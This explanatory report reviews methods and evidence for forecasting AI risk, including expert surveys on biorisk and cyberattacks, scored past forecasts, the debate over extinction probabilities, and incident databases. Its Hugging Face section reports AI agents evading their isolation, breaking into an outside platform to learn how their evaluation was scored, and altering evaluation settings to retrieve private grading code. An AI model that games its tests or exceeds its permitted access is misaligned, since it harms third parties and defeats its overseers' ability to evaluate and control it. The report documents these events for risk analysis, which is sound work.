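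Cooke invented the method and co-wrote most of the favourable studies, although the data are public and others can check them. A more serious limitation is that all these comparisons test the weights on seed questions, because the quantities the panels were set up to estimate are rarely observed. Seed questions are most clearly useful for finding people like Expert B, whose narrow ranges repeatedly miss the true value.

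### The risk of a human-caused epidemic

Forecasters have applied parts of this approach to AI. For the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about one harm, a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. They also asked how its probability would change if AI reached certain abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives these medians for the experts:

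| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to do a difficult virology task | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were protections against people tricking AI models into giving dangerous help, and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The experts expected them to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. This may be the study's most useful result for governments and AI companies, because they can act on it.

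Most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists on the test until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them. Given that result, the experts' answers, taken literally, implied a risk of 1.5% for 2028, five times their baseline.

There are reasons not to take these estimates literally. An expert who imagines AI passing a hard test in the distant future probably also imagines it having other dangerous abilities by then. If AI passes much sooner, the test may have been easier than she thought, and passing it is weaker evidence of danger. But experts who underestimated AI's progress so badly may also have underestimated the harm it can do.

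*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the institute's later survey of 77 forecasters. By then AI had passed the virology test, and the institute had widened the definition of the event to include outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Even so, the median estimate of the risk for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline. This panel had a different mix of members, so individual forecasters may not have contradicted their earlier estimates, but the panel clearly did not treat the test result as a fivefold increase in risk.

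They also predicted the result of an experiment in which Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks. About half could use the internet, and the rest could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their safeguards removed.

| Share of novices who complete all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
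| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, gave the estimates furthest from the result. However, only about nine people in the whole trial completed the tasks, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from AI. It also tested models that are now well over a year old.

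After learning the result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, so the agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. If a repeat of the trial found that half the participants could complete the tasks, the median forecaster would put the risk at 1.3%.

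A board that relied on the virology test would have multiplied its risk estimate by five, while one that relied on the trial would have cut it by a third. Both results concerned the AI models of 2025. Before agreeing to act when AI passes a test, a board should ask why passing it would make the harm more likely.

The trial also gave the institute 12 questions with known answers, similar to Cooke's seed questions, and Parry and colleagues used them to rank the forecasters. The 15 most accurate had given a median outbreak risk of 0.18% in the original survey, not far below the 0.3% for the whole group. Individual forecasters differed far more, with the middle half of all estimates running from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

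### A cyber-risk estimate built from steps

Asking for the probability of an epidemic leaves most of the reasoning inside the expert's head. Analysts can instead break the harm into parts and ask about each. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Murray and Quarks work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. For each kind of attack, they calculated

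expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year. 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $500,000 of damage, for a total of $50 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 20%, the total would slightly more than double, because the increases multiply.

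Murray and colleagues further divided the chance of success into the steps an attacker must complete. They asked for the probability of each step given success at the previous one, and multiplied the answers. Data from past attacks, reviewed by specialists, provided a baseline for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.

To estimate what AI adds, the team used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, each with 40 cybersecurity problems. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited used the IDEA protocol to estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve problems up to a given difficulty. They did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert made 50 sets of estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty. That was too much work to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the team used an AI model,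 Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts.

A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that person's ranges, and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times produced a range of possible damage instead of one figure. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in October 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline, with the largest proportional increase in phishing. Damage was higher still for an AI that could solve every benchmark task. The 2025 models are now more than a year old, so a board should look at the result for the more capable AI instead.

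Ransomware attacks on small companies were the only scenario that both groups assessed. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The human average was higher than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, because a few very high values pulled it up. The human experts disagreed more about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack than about the chance of completing a step, so better data on those quantities would narrow the estimate the most.

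Oddly, the simulated experts' estimates suggested that AI would reduce the expected damage in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues think this is partly because the simulated experts expected 2025 AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, and partly because they left out the rare, very large losses included in the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions but consider comparisons between scenarios useful. Those comparisons also deserve caution, because eight of the nine scenarios rely on simulated experts.

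The chain's main advantage is that people can check each step separately. The LEAP panel's forecasts of total cybercrime losses give a finance director a figure to plan with, but a chain also lets her security manager replace a number that is wrong for their industry, such as the attempts per attacker, and see how much the total changes. Two people who disagree about the total can also find the step they disagree on.

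### Missing pathways and unsuitable seed questions

A chain covers only the routes to harm that someone thought to include. Murray and colleagues chose attacks that are already common or realistic, and they say their method cannot handle entirely new kinds of attack, which have no past frequency to start from. If AI makes such attacks possible, the total will be too low. Their models also leave out improved defences and the safeguards that might keep attackers from using an AI model's full abilities, and these omissions push the total up. The benchmarks contain no tasks on manipulating people, which matters a great deal in phishing.

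Multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. If an analyst's estimate of each of the four factors is twice the true value, the final figure is 16 times too high. Past losses would expose an error that large for a long-established crime. But analysts would have no record to correct their estimates of most of the factors for a harm that has never occurred, such as people losing control of an AI system.

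Seed questions could help show whose estimates of those links to trust, but Murray and colleagues used none and gave all nine human experts equal influence. Suitable questions would be hard to find, because the nearest available subjects to an AI catastrophe are benchmark scores, laboratory trials and counts of past incidents. Hanea and Nane say that researchers don't yet know how well experts' skill in one subject transfers to a neighbouring one.

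The classical model works with quantities, such as a number of cases or a sum of money. Cooke proposed a version for yes-or-no events, but it needs many more seed questions and analysts have rarely used it. An insurer can avoid this problem by asking for the number of claims or the total loss in a year. That approach doesn't work for human extinction, which can happen only once.

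## How accurate past forecasts about AI have been

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, but many other forecasts about AI were short-range, and the dates for some of these have passed. Most forecasts of what AI would be able to do were too low. Forecasts of its effects on business, public opinion and safety have included both overestimates and underestimates.

### The tournament's first results

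The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions, the ones whose outcomes people knew by mid-2025. On four questions about AI, it gives the probability that each group had put on the result AI then achieved:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
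| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI did better than both groups expected on all four questions, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more. They had given a 2.3% chance to the Olympiad gold medal that AI won in 2025. Several AI systems got full marks at the 2026 Olympiad, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

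The four misses are weaker evidence than they look, because a forecaster who misjudged one trend, the general improvement in language models, would have missed all four.

The Forecasting Research Institute found "overall performance parity" between experts and superforecasters across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce.

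The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on questions about green technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, but superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters on AI, where this made their forecasts more accurate. Their better result on AI may therefore reflect a greater readiness to expect progress as much as a better understanding of AI.

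Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as the bottom 3% of participants. Yet individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat the trend rule. Many questions favored the rules because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that never happened. Still, a board that receives a forecast of something with past data, such as fraud losses, should ask what the figure would be if the current trend continued and why the forecast differs.

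### A survey about 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited people to forecast the year ahead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that helped analyse the results, describes the 421 participants as mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%.

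| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
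| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the earlier forecasts as about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern. The description of the benchmark forecasts is fair for three of the five benchmarks, but forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench and almost 13 points too low on OSWorld. Epoch AI corrected the final OSWorld score upwards after writing its analysis.

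Part of the error on revenue came from the survey itself, which gave an out-of-date starting figure. The three companies' combined revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting figure, but it grew almost fivefold.

The error on Cybench is the most relevant to harm. Some forecasters expected a low published score because they thought companies would avoid reporting a high one, which would suggest that a model was good at cyberattacks. These forecasters may have judged the technology correctly but misjudged what companies would publish.

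The survey questions closest to the subject of danger were about OpenAI's own risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for model autonomy, which includes the ability to resist being shut down, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. The Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge the group by, but they provide no evidence that its skill at forecasting benchmarks extended to risk.

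Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much AI would help non-experts to make biological weapons. Its evidence is that they wrongly predicted OpenAI's rating, which is the company's own judgement of what a model could do. The laboratory trial described earlier found that AI gave novices no benefit, but it was small and tested models older than GPT-5.2, the one Epoch AI has in mind, so it is still unclear whether the forecasters also misjudged the danger.

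### Forecasts that were years too late

The LEAP panel made a larger error on a programming test. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 33% forecast for 2030 soon after the survey closed. The median forecast for 2026 was therefore at least 19 points too low.

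A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the section had only 15 problems at the time, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and the best earlier models had solved one each. A model able to solve 14% of such problems would get five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for GPT-5.2's score, but a score based on 15 problems is a rough measure of ability.

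The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in October 2023 looked much further ahead. Grace and colleagues combined their answers into a date by which each milestone had a 50% chance of being feasible. Three of the latest dates were:

- **2050:** solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem
- **2045:** routinely devise and prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal
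- **2042:** carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference

The forecast for the open problem now looks more than twenty years too late. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic's mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that other mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs the next day. OpenAI had released a solution to another Millennium Prize problem, Navier–Stokes, in September.

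Strictly, the Riemann proof does not meet the milestone, because Grace and colleagues specified that AI must solve the problem "without more input from humans". According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But the survey counted a task as feasible if a well-funded laboratory could achieve it within a year if it chose to. After two prize problems in three months, few people would still give 2050 as the year by which that has an even chance of happening.

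The 2045 milestone requires AI to think of the theorems as well as prove them. These proofs are weaker evidence about that milestone because people posed both problems long ago. The 2042 forecast also looks too late, because *Pacing the Frontier* reports that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but no one has assessed whether that milestone has been met.

If the researchers' 50% dates were perfectly calibrated, half of all milestones would arrive before them, so one early arrival would not show that the researchers were wrong. A fair check has to cover the whole list, as two checks of the 2016 survey did. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, based on what AI could do by early 2023. The score would have been worse if the researchers had expected everything to take one and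 a half times as long (0.26) or to come correspondingly sooner (0.29). Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* also graded the survey and called its overall pace "just right".

A score of 0.21 is only a little better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, so the researchers were much better at judging the general pace than at telling which milestones would come first. They also drew the wrong lesson from the years that followed. By the 2022 and 2023 surveys, forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks that can be compared with 2016 had moved later, shortly before advances showed that the longest forecasts were far too late. A good record on pace up to 2023 did not ensure accurate forecasts for the next three years.

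### From ability to harm

Superforecasters underestimated AI's progress, but that seems to be only a partial reason to think their 0.38% estimate for extinction by 2100 is too low. In the tournament's follow-up survey, a sixfold gap remained between superforecasters and AI experts even when both assumed the same advance in AI.

The rest of the gap concerns what happens once AI has an ability. For harm to follow, people have to use the ability or lose control of it, safeguards have to fail, and governments, companies and possible victims have to respond too late. Forecasters can extend the trend in a benchmark score, but most of these later steps have no such trend. The AI Digest forecasters are a small example of the problem, since they did better on benchmarks than on revenue or public concern.

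Forecasts of harm can also change the outcome, because they may lead people to prevent the harm, whereas a prediction that AI will score 80% on a test has little effect on the score. Suppose a harm has a 10% chance of happening if nobody acts and a 2% chance if a regulator does. If the regulator acts and nothing happens, the forecaster who said 10% looks like an alarmist, although her warning may have prevented the harm. One reader of an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, discussed below, similarly argued that even if people were sure to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, it would be a mistake to call the risk zero and stop looking for asteroids.

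To test whether accurate short-range forecasters hold a distinctive view of long-range risks, the institute compared participants' scores on the 38 questions with their estimates of how likely several catastrophes are by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later. The forecasting record therefore does not yet favour either the worried or the unworried. Neither result shows that accuracy is irrelevant to long-range risk, however, because 38 questions over three years make a short test.

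More of the tournament's questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so the outcome will be some evidence of which group better judged the pace of AI progress, though not direct evidence about harm.

### How many cases a check needs

Forecasts of a rare harm are hard to check even if the harm has happened before. As the example of 20 firms showed, one year without accidents does little to distinguish a 5% risk from a 1% risk. If each firm in each year counts as one case, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no accident in *n* cases at a 5% rate is 0.95^*n*. By the usual 95% standard, a statistician rejects the 5% rate once this chance falls below 5%, which takes 59 cases without an accident. Rejecting a 1% rate takes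 299 such cases.

Independent cases are hard to find. If 59 firms use the same AI model, one fault could affect all of them or none, so a year without incident across the group may provide little more evidence than one case. Observing one firm for 59 years would be no better, because the AI will have changed completely.

A Brier score does not reveal a wrong rate either. If an event's true probability is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, her expected score is

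*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

A forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of two parts. The first is the same for everyone who forecasts the event, and the second is a penalty equal to the square of the gap between her estimate and the true probability. If the true probability is 1% and she says 5%, the penalty is 0.04², or 0.0016. That error barely affects her score, but it could lead a board to spend five times too much. If she says 70% on an ordinary question, a rival says 60%, and the event happens, she gains 0.07 on the rival, enough to cancel more than 40 such penalties. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent overall score and still exaggerate every small risk. She can also understate small risks, since saying 1% when the true probability is 5% carries the same expected penalty.

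### The case against extinction probabilities

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters could justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or their own record of accurate forecasts, but that none of these is available for extinction from AI.

Insurers predict a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a "reference class". For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

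Theory can help estimate a risk when there are no past cases to count, as it does for large asteroid impacts. No one has recorded an impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics to estimate roughly what size of asteroid would cause a global catastrophe. There is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

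A good record of forecasting elections would not make someone believable if she announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, because the two skills have no clear connection. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare two hypothetical forecasters of rare events. One always states the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The researchers calculate that, with the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead.

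The figure of a trillion questions overstates the problem, because the two forecasters being compared answer different sets of questions, and luck in which questions each one gets affects their scores far more than the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, though that is still more than anyone will answer. An organiser who asked only about rare events would need far fewer, as the figure of 299 shows. Exaggerated estimates of small risks can therefore be detected where there are many comparable cases, as there are for insurance claims. There are none for extinction, so the conclusion still holds there even though a trillion is too high.

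Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. They blame self-selection and scoring rules with no limit on the penalty for giving 0% to an event that then happens, which encourages forecasters to lean high. Such rules can explain little about the tournament's long-range figures, because the institute mostly paid nothing for those forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think whoever wants to restrict people's freedom carries the burden of proof. That may be a good principle for a government, but it cannot show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

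Anyone who does use the figures has been advised to trust superforecasters over AI experts, because earlier research had found that subject experts forecast less well. Results on the tournament's scored questions have since weakened the case for that advice.

Their objection is also narrower than the title suggests. It concerns public policy, where a government has to justify restrictions to people who disagree. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, and they favour forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, which can be checked against what happens.

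### The number inside every decision

The best reply, which also answers Shendruk's objection to hunches, is that a board's decision implies a probability even if no director states one. Suppose a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent a loss of £100 million. A board that weighs only expected costs and turns the precaution down is acting as if the chance of the loss were less than 1%.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, applies this argument to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claims. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", which is an estimate without a number. They also predict that restricting AI development would increase the risk, and the product manager asks by how much. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident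 that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a sensible policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

The Metaculus employee also argues that judgement can be informative without a good reference class. In December 2021, the site's users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, while some newspapers were still saying that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is one success, chosen by someone who works for the site, and the forecasters could watch troop movements and learned the outcome within weeks. It shows that a unique event can be predictable, but it is little evidence for the accuracy of a figure for 2100.

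Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no evidence can show a board whether 0.38% or 3% is closer to the truth, so neither figure deserves trust merely because of who produced it. This is no reason to think the risk is small. The reply shows that a decision-maker needs some probability, but it gives no reason to trust any particular person's estimate.

Putting forecasts in numbers also lets other people find mistakes in them. The Metaculus employee imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. The sceptic gives a 1% chance to a hugely disruptive cyberattack that uses AI, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The response presents these as reasonable beliefs, but they contradict each other. Multiplying 1% by one in a thousand gives a one in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe after such an attack, which is ten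 times the chance she gives to a catastrophe from any cause. Nobody could have found this error if she had said only that a catastrophe was very unlikely.

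## Recorded harm from AI and what it can tell a forecaster

Besides checking whether a person's probabilities contradict each other, forecasters can compare them with the harm that AI has already caused. The available records mix claims of very different strength:

- **Alleged harm:** someone claims that AI caused it, but no court or investigator has confirmed the claim. Lawsuits that blame chatbots for suicides belong here.
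- **Attributed harm:** an official body or investigator has concluded that AI played a part. Canada's government, for example, attributed breaches of its networks in 2026 to attackers using AI.
- **Proven harm:** a court or regulator has ruled on the facts, or the organisation responsible has admitted them. US judges have sanctioned several lawyers for citing cases that AI had made up.

Small harms such as AI-generated citations to court cases that don't exist are among the best proven, because anyone can look up whether a case exists. It is much harder to prove that a chatbot caused a death.

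### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harm involving AI. People submit news articles, court filings and other documents, and editors decide whether they describe an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a document to describe a specific event, an identifiable AI system and some harm or near harm, with adequate evidence. The editors also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They do not judge whether the claims are true, which is why many incident titles contain "allegedly" or "reportedly".

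The editors can record an event as a "near harm" when something outside the AI system prevented the harm, such as a bank employee who stops a customer from sending money to a fraudster who has cloned a relative's voice. They usually leave out cases where a safeguard worked as designed, such as a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down.

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorts the 148 records added from May to July 2026 as follows:

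| Type of incident | Records |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political influence and propaganda | 25 |
| Errors in legal filings, policy papers and journalism | 19 |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Fake sexual images | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, delusion or violence | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
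| Decisions by public bodies and civil rights | 8 |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 |

Each record counts as one, however large the harm. A delivery robot that ran into a Chicago bus shelter has one record, and so does a moderation system that reportedly banned more than 8,000 Discord users by mistake. Several articles about one event share a record, and a later lawsuit does not create a new one. But the editors may create one record for a whole fraud or propaganda campaign and others for single events within it, so some harm appears twice.

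The editors added 466 records in the year to July 2026. The number added per quarter rose from 101 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2025) to 148, partly because of what the editors chose to look for. Fourteen of the 25 political records concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people, because Atherton noticed faked election videos there and then searched older local news. Some of the other new records concern old events, including an arrest in 2021.

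Atherton and McGregor expect the archive to contain too many cases from wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language news, and too few from inside private organisations. They also warn against treating the counts as safety rates. Eighteen incidents with physical systems mean little without the number of trips the vehicles and robots made.

The records give some idea of how harm comes about. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, an older classification, tagged 51% of the database's incidents as intentional. Forecasting intentional harm requires predicting what criminals will choose to do as well as how well AI will work.

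### The OECD's monitor

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to compile a much larger collection. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A news service groups articles about the same event and passes on the groups that concern AI. Language models discard the irrelevant ones and divide the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause harm. Another model writes the summaries. The OECD does not verify the articles.

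In early December 2026, the public page of the OECD's AI incidents monitor, AIM, listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards. Many of these are not cases of harm. Of 17 entries dated 1 December, six were hazards, including a plan to put an AI data centre into orbit and a former OpenAI researcher's warning that asset prices could collapse.

The software also makes mistakes. One entry combined breaches of Canadian government systems with a British test in which OpenAI models broke into a simulated network, and the software classified the test as actual harm. A second entry from the same day apparently covered the same Canadian breaches. Long-running stories are especially likely to appear more than once, because the system adds articles to an event for only four days and, as the OECD acknowledges, is likely to record later ones as separate events.

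The monitor adds about 30 entries a day, or nearly 11,000 a year, which is more than 20 times as many as the AI Incident Database adds. Almost all of that difference comes from how the two decide what to count. The OECD also notes that media coverage of incidents has grown recently but has fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither trend measures how often AI causes harm, since both depend on what journalists cover. A director who reads that AI incidents are rising sharply should ask which collection the figure comes from and whether it includes warnings.

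### Online crime reported to the FBI

Financial losses have better records, because victims report amounts and the FBI publishes totals every year. In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), complaints that mention AI account for a small part of the nearly $21 billion lost:

| | All complaints | Complaints mentioning AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Total losses | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
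| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email fraud | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% |

The FBI counts a complaint as "AI related" if it mentions AI. The count may therefore include people who lost money to fake "AI trading" schemes run without any AI, and it misses people who never suspected that a voice on the telephone was a clone. The FBI believes many victims of investment fraud do not realise how far AI may be involved, so the true figure may well be higher than $893 million.

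Sixteen ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and none had a recorded loss. That zero can be misleading, because the FBI's ransomware figures leave out lost business, wages and repairs, and some victims report no amount at all.

Many victims never report the crime. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America estimated true losses for 2025 at $148.2 billion, and losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the federation seems to have used the same multiplier for each. If it did, its estimate provides no separate evidence about how many victims of AI fraud don't report it.

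### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

The FBI's figures predate a rise in cyberattacks by people using AI. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

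Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, a pace of about 1,600 a month, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). In Canada, attackers using AI tools compromised 125,000 government documents and affected 4,600 people and organisations, according to the OECD monitor's summary of news reports. The same source describes AI-assisted attacks on US federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure.

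These attributions don't establish how much of the damage AI caused. Investigators may be able to tell that an attacker used AI, but not whether the attack would have failed without it. The Japanese count covers all breaches through unauthorised access, and although AI is suspected in many of them, nobody has published the share that involved it. A board can act on the British advice without knowing how much damage AI caused, since ordinary security measures protect against attacks with or without AI.

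### Deaths alleged in lawsuits

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued it in June. They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harm. OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading" protections for young users. Futurism reported in October that Character.AI, a companion chatbot company that announced its bankruptcy that month, had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users.

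The chatbot's alleged role varies widely across the cases Atherton lists. In one, OpenAI allegedly failed to intervene in conversations before a user's suicide, and in another, ChatGPT allegedly helped a user plan a mass shooting at Florida State University. The database's editors continue to call a harm alleged if the company settles without admitting fault, so some of these harms may always be listed that way.

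A conversation with a chatbot shortly before a suicide does not show that the chatbot caused the death. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and ten in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide in a year without it. About 10,000 users would then die by suicide that year even if the chatbot had no effect, and many might have talked to it beforehand. To measure its effect, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who do not use chatbots. Lawsuits do not provide that comparison, and they leave out deaths where the family never saw the conversations. The number of suits could therefore be far above or far below the number of deaths chatbots have caused.

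### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI also disclosed that five agents had changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code on its own research computers, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). A 19 August entry in the OECD monitor reports that OpenAI slowed its AI development after the attack. California sued the company in November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

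OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", so the intrusion is not in dispute. The harm in these accounts was unauthorised access and tampering, far below the 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage that the forecasting panel considered. It was a near miss, because agents with a more destructive aim might have used the same access to do much more damage.

### The International AI Safety Report 2026

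More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviewed the evidence on AI risks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. They found that present harms such as AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images were well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remained limited. They also found that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in cyberattacks.

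Bengio and colleagues based their assessment of the largest future risk, that people permanently lose control of AI systems, on what the systems could do. They judged that the AI of the time lacked the necessary abilities but was improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision. The break-in five months later fits that trend, though an intrusion during a test is far less serious than a permanent loss of control.

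### Base rates for frequent harms

When a harm is frequent, a forecaster can start from its base rate among the people or organisations exposed to it. In 2025 the FBI received roughly one AI-related complaint for every 15,000 of the about 340 million people in the United States. An insurer could start with that rate, adjust it for unreported cases and for the customers it covers, and ask anyone who proposes a much higher figure to explain the difference.

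If the cases are independent, chance makes a count of 22,364 complaints differ from the underlying yearly number by only about 1%, so definitions and unreported cases are much bigger sources of error. But if a harm has happened only four times in some period, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number in another period of the same length is about 1 to 10, so the base rate can rule out only extreme estimates.

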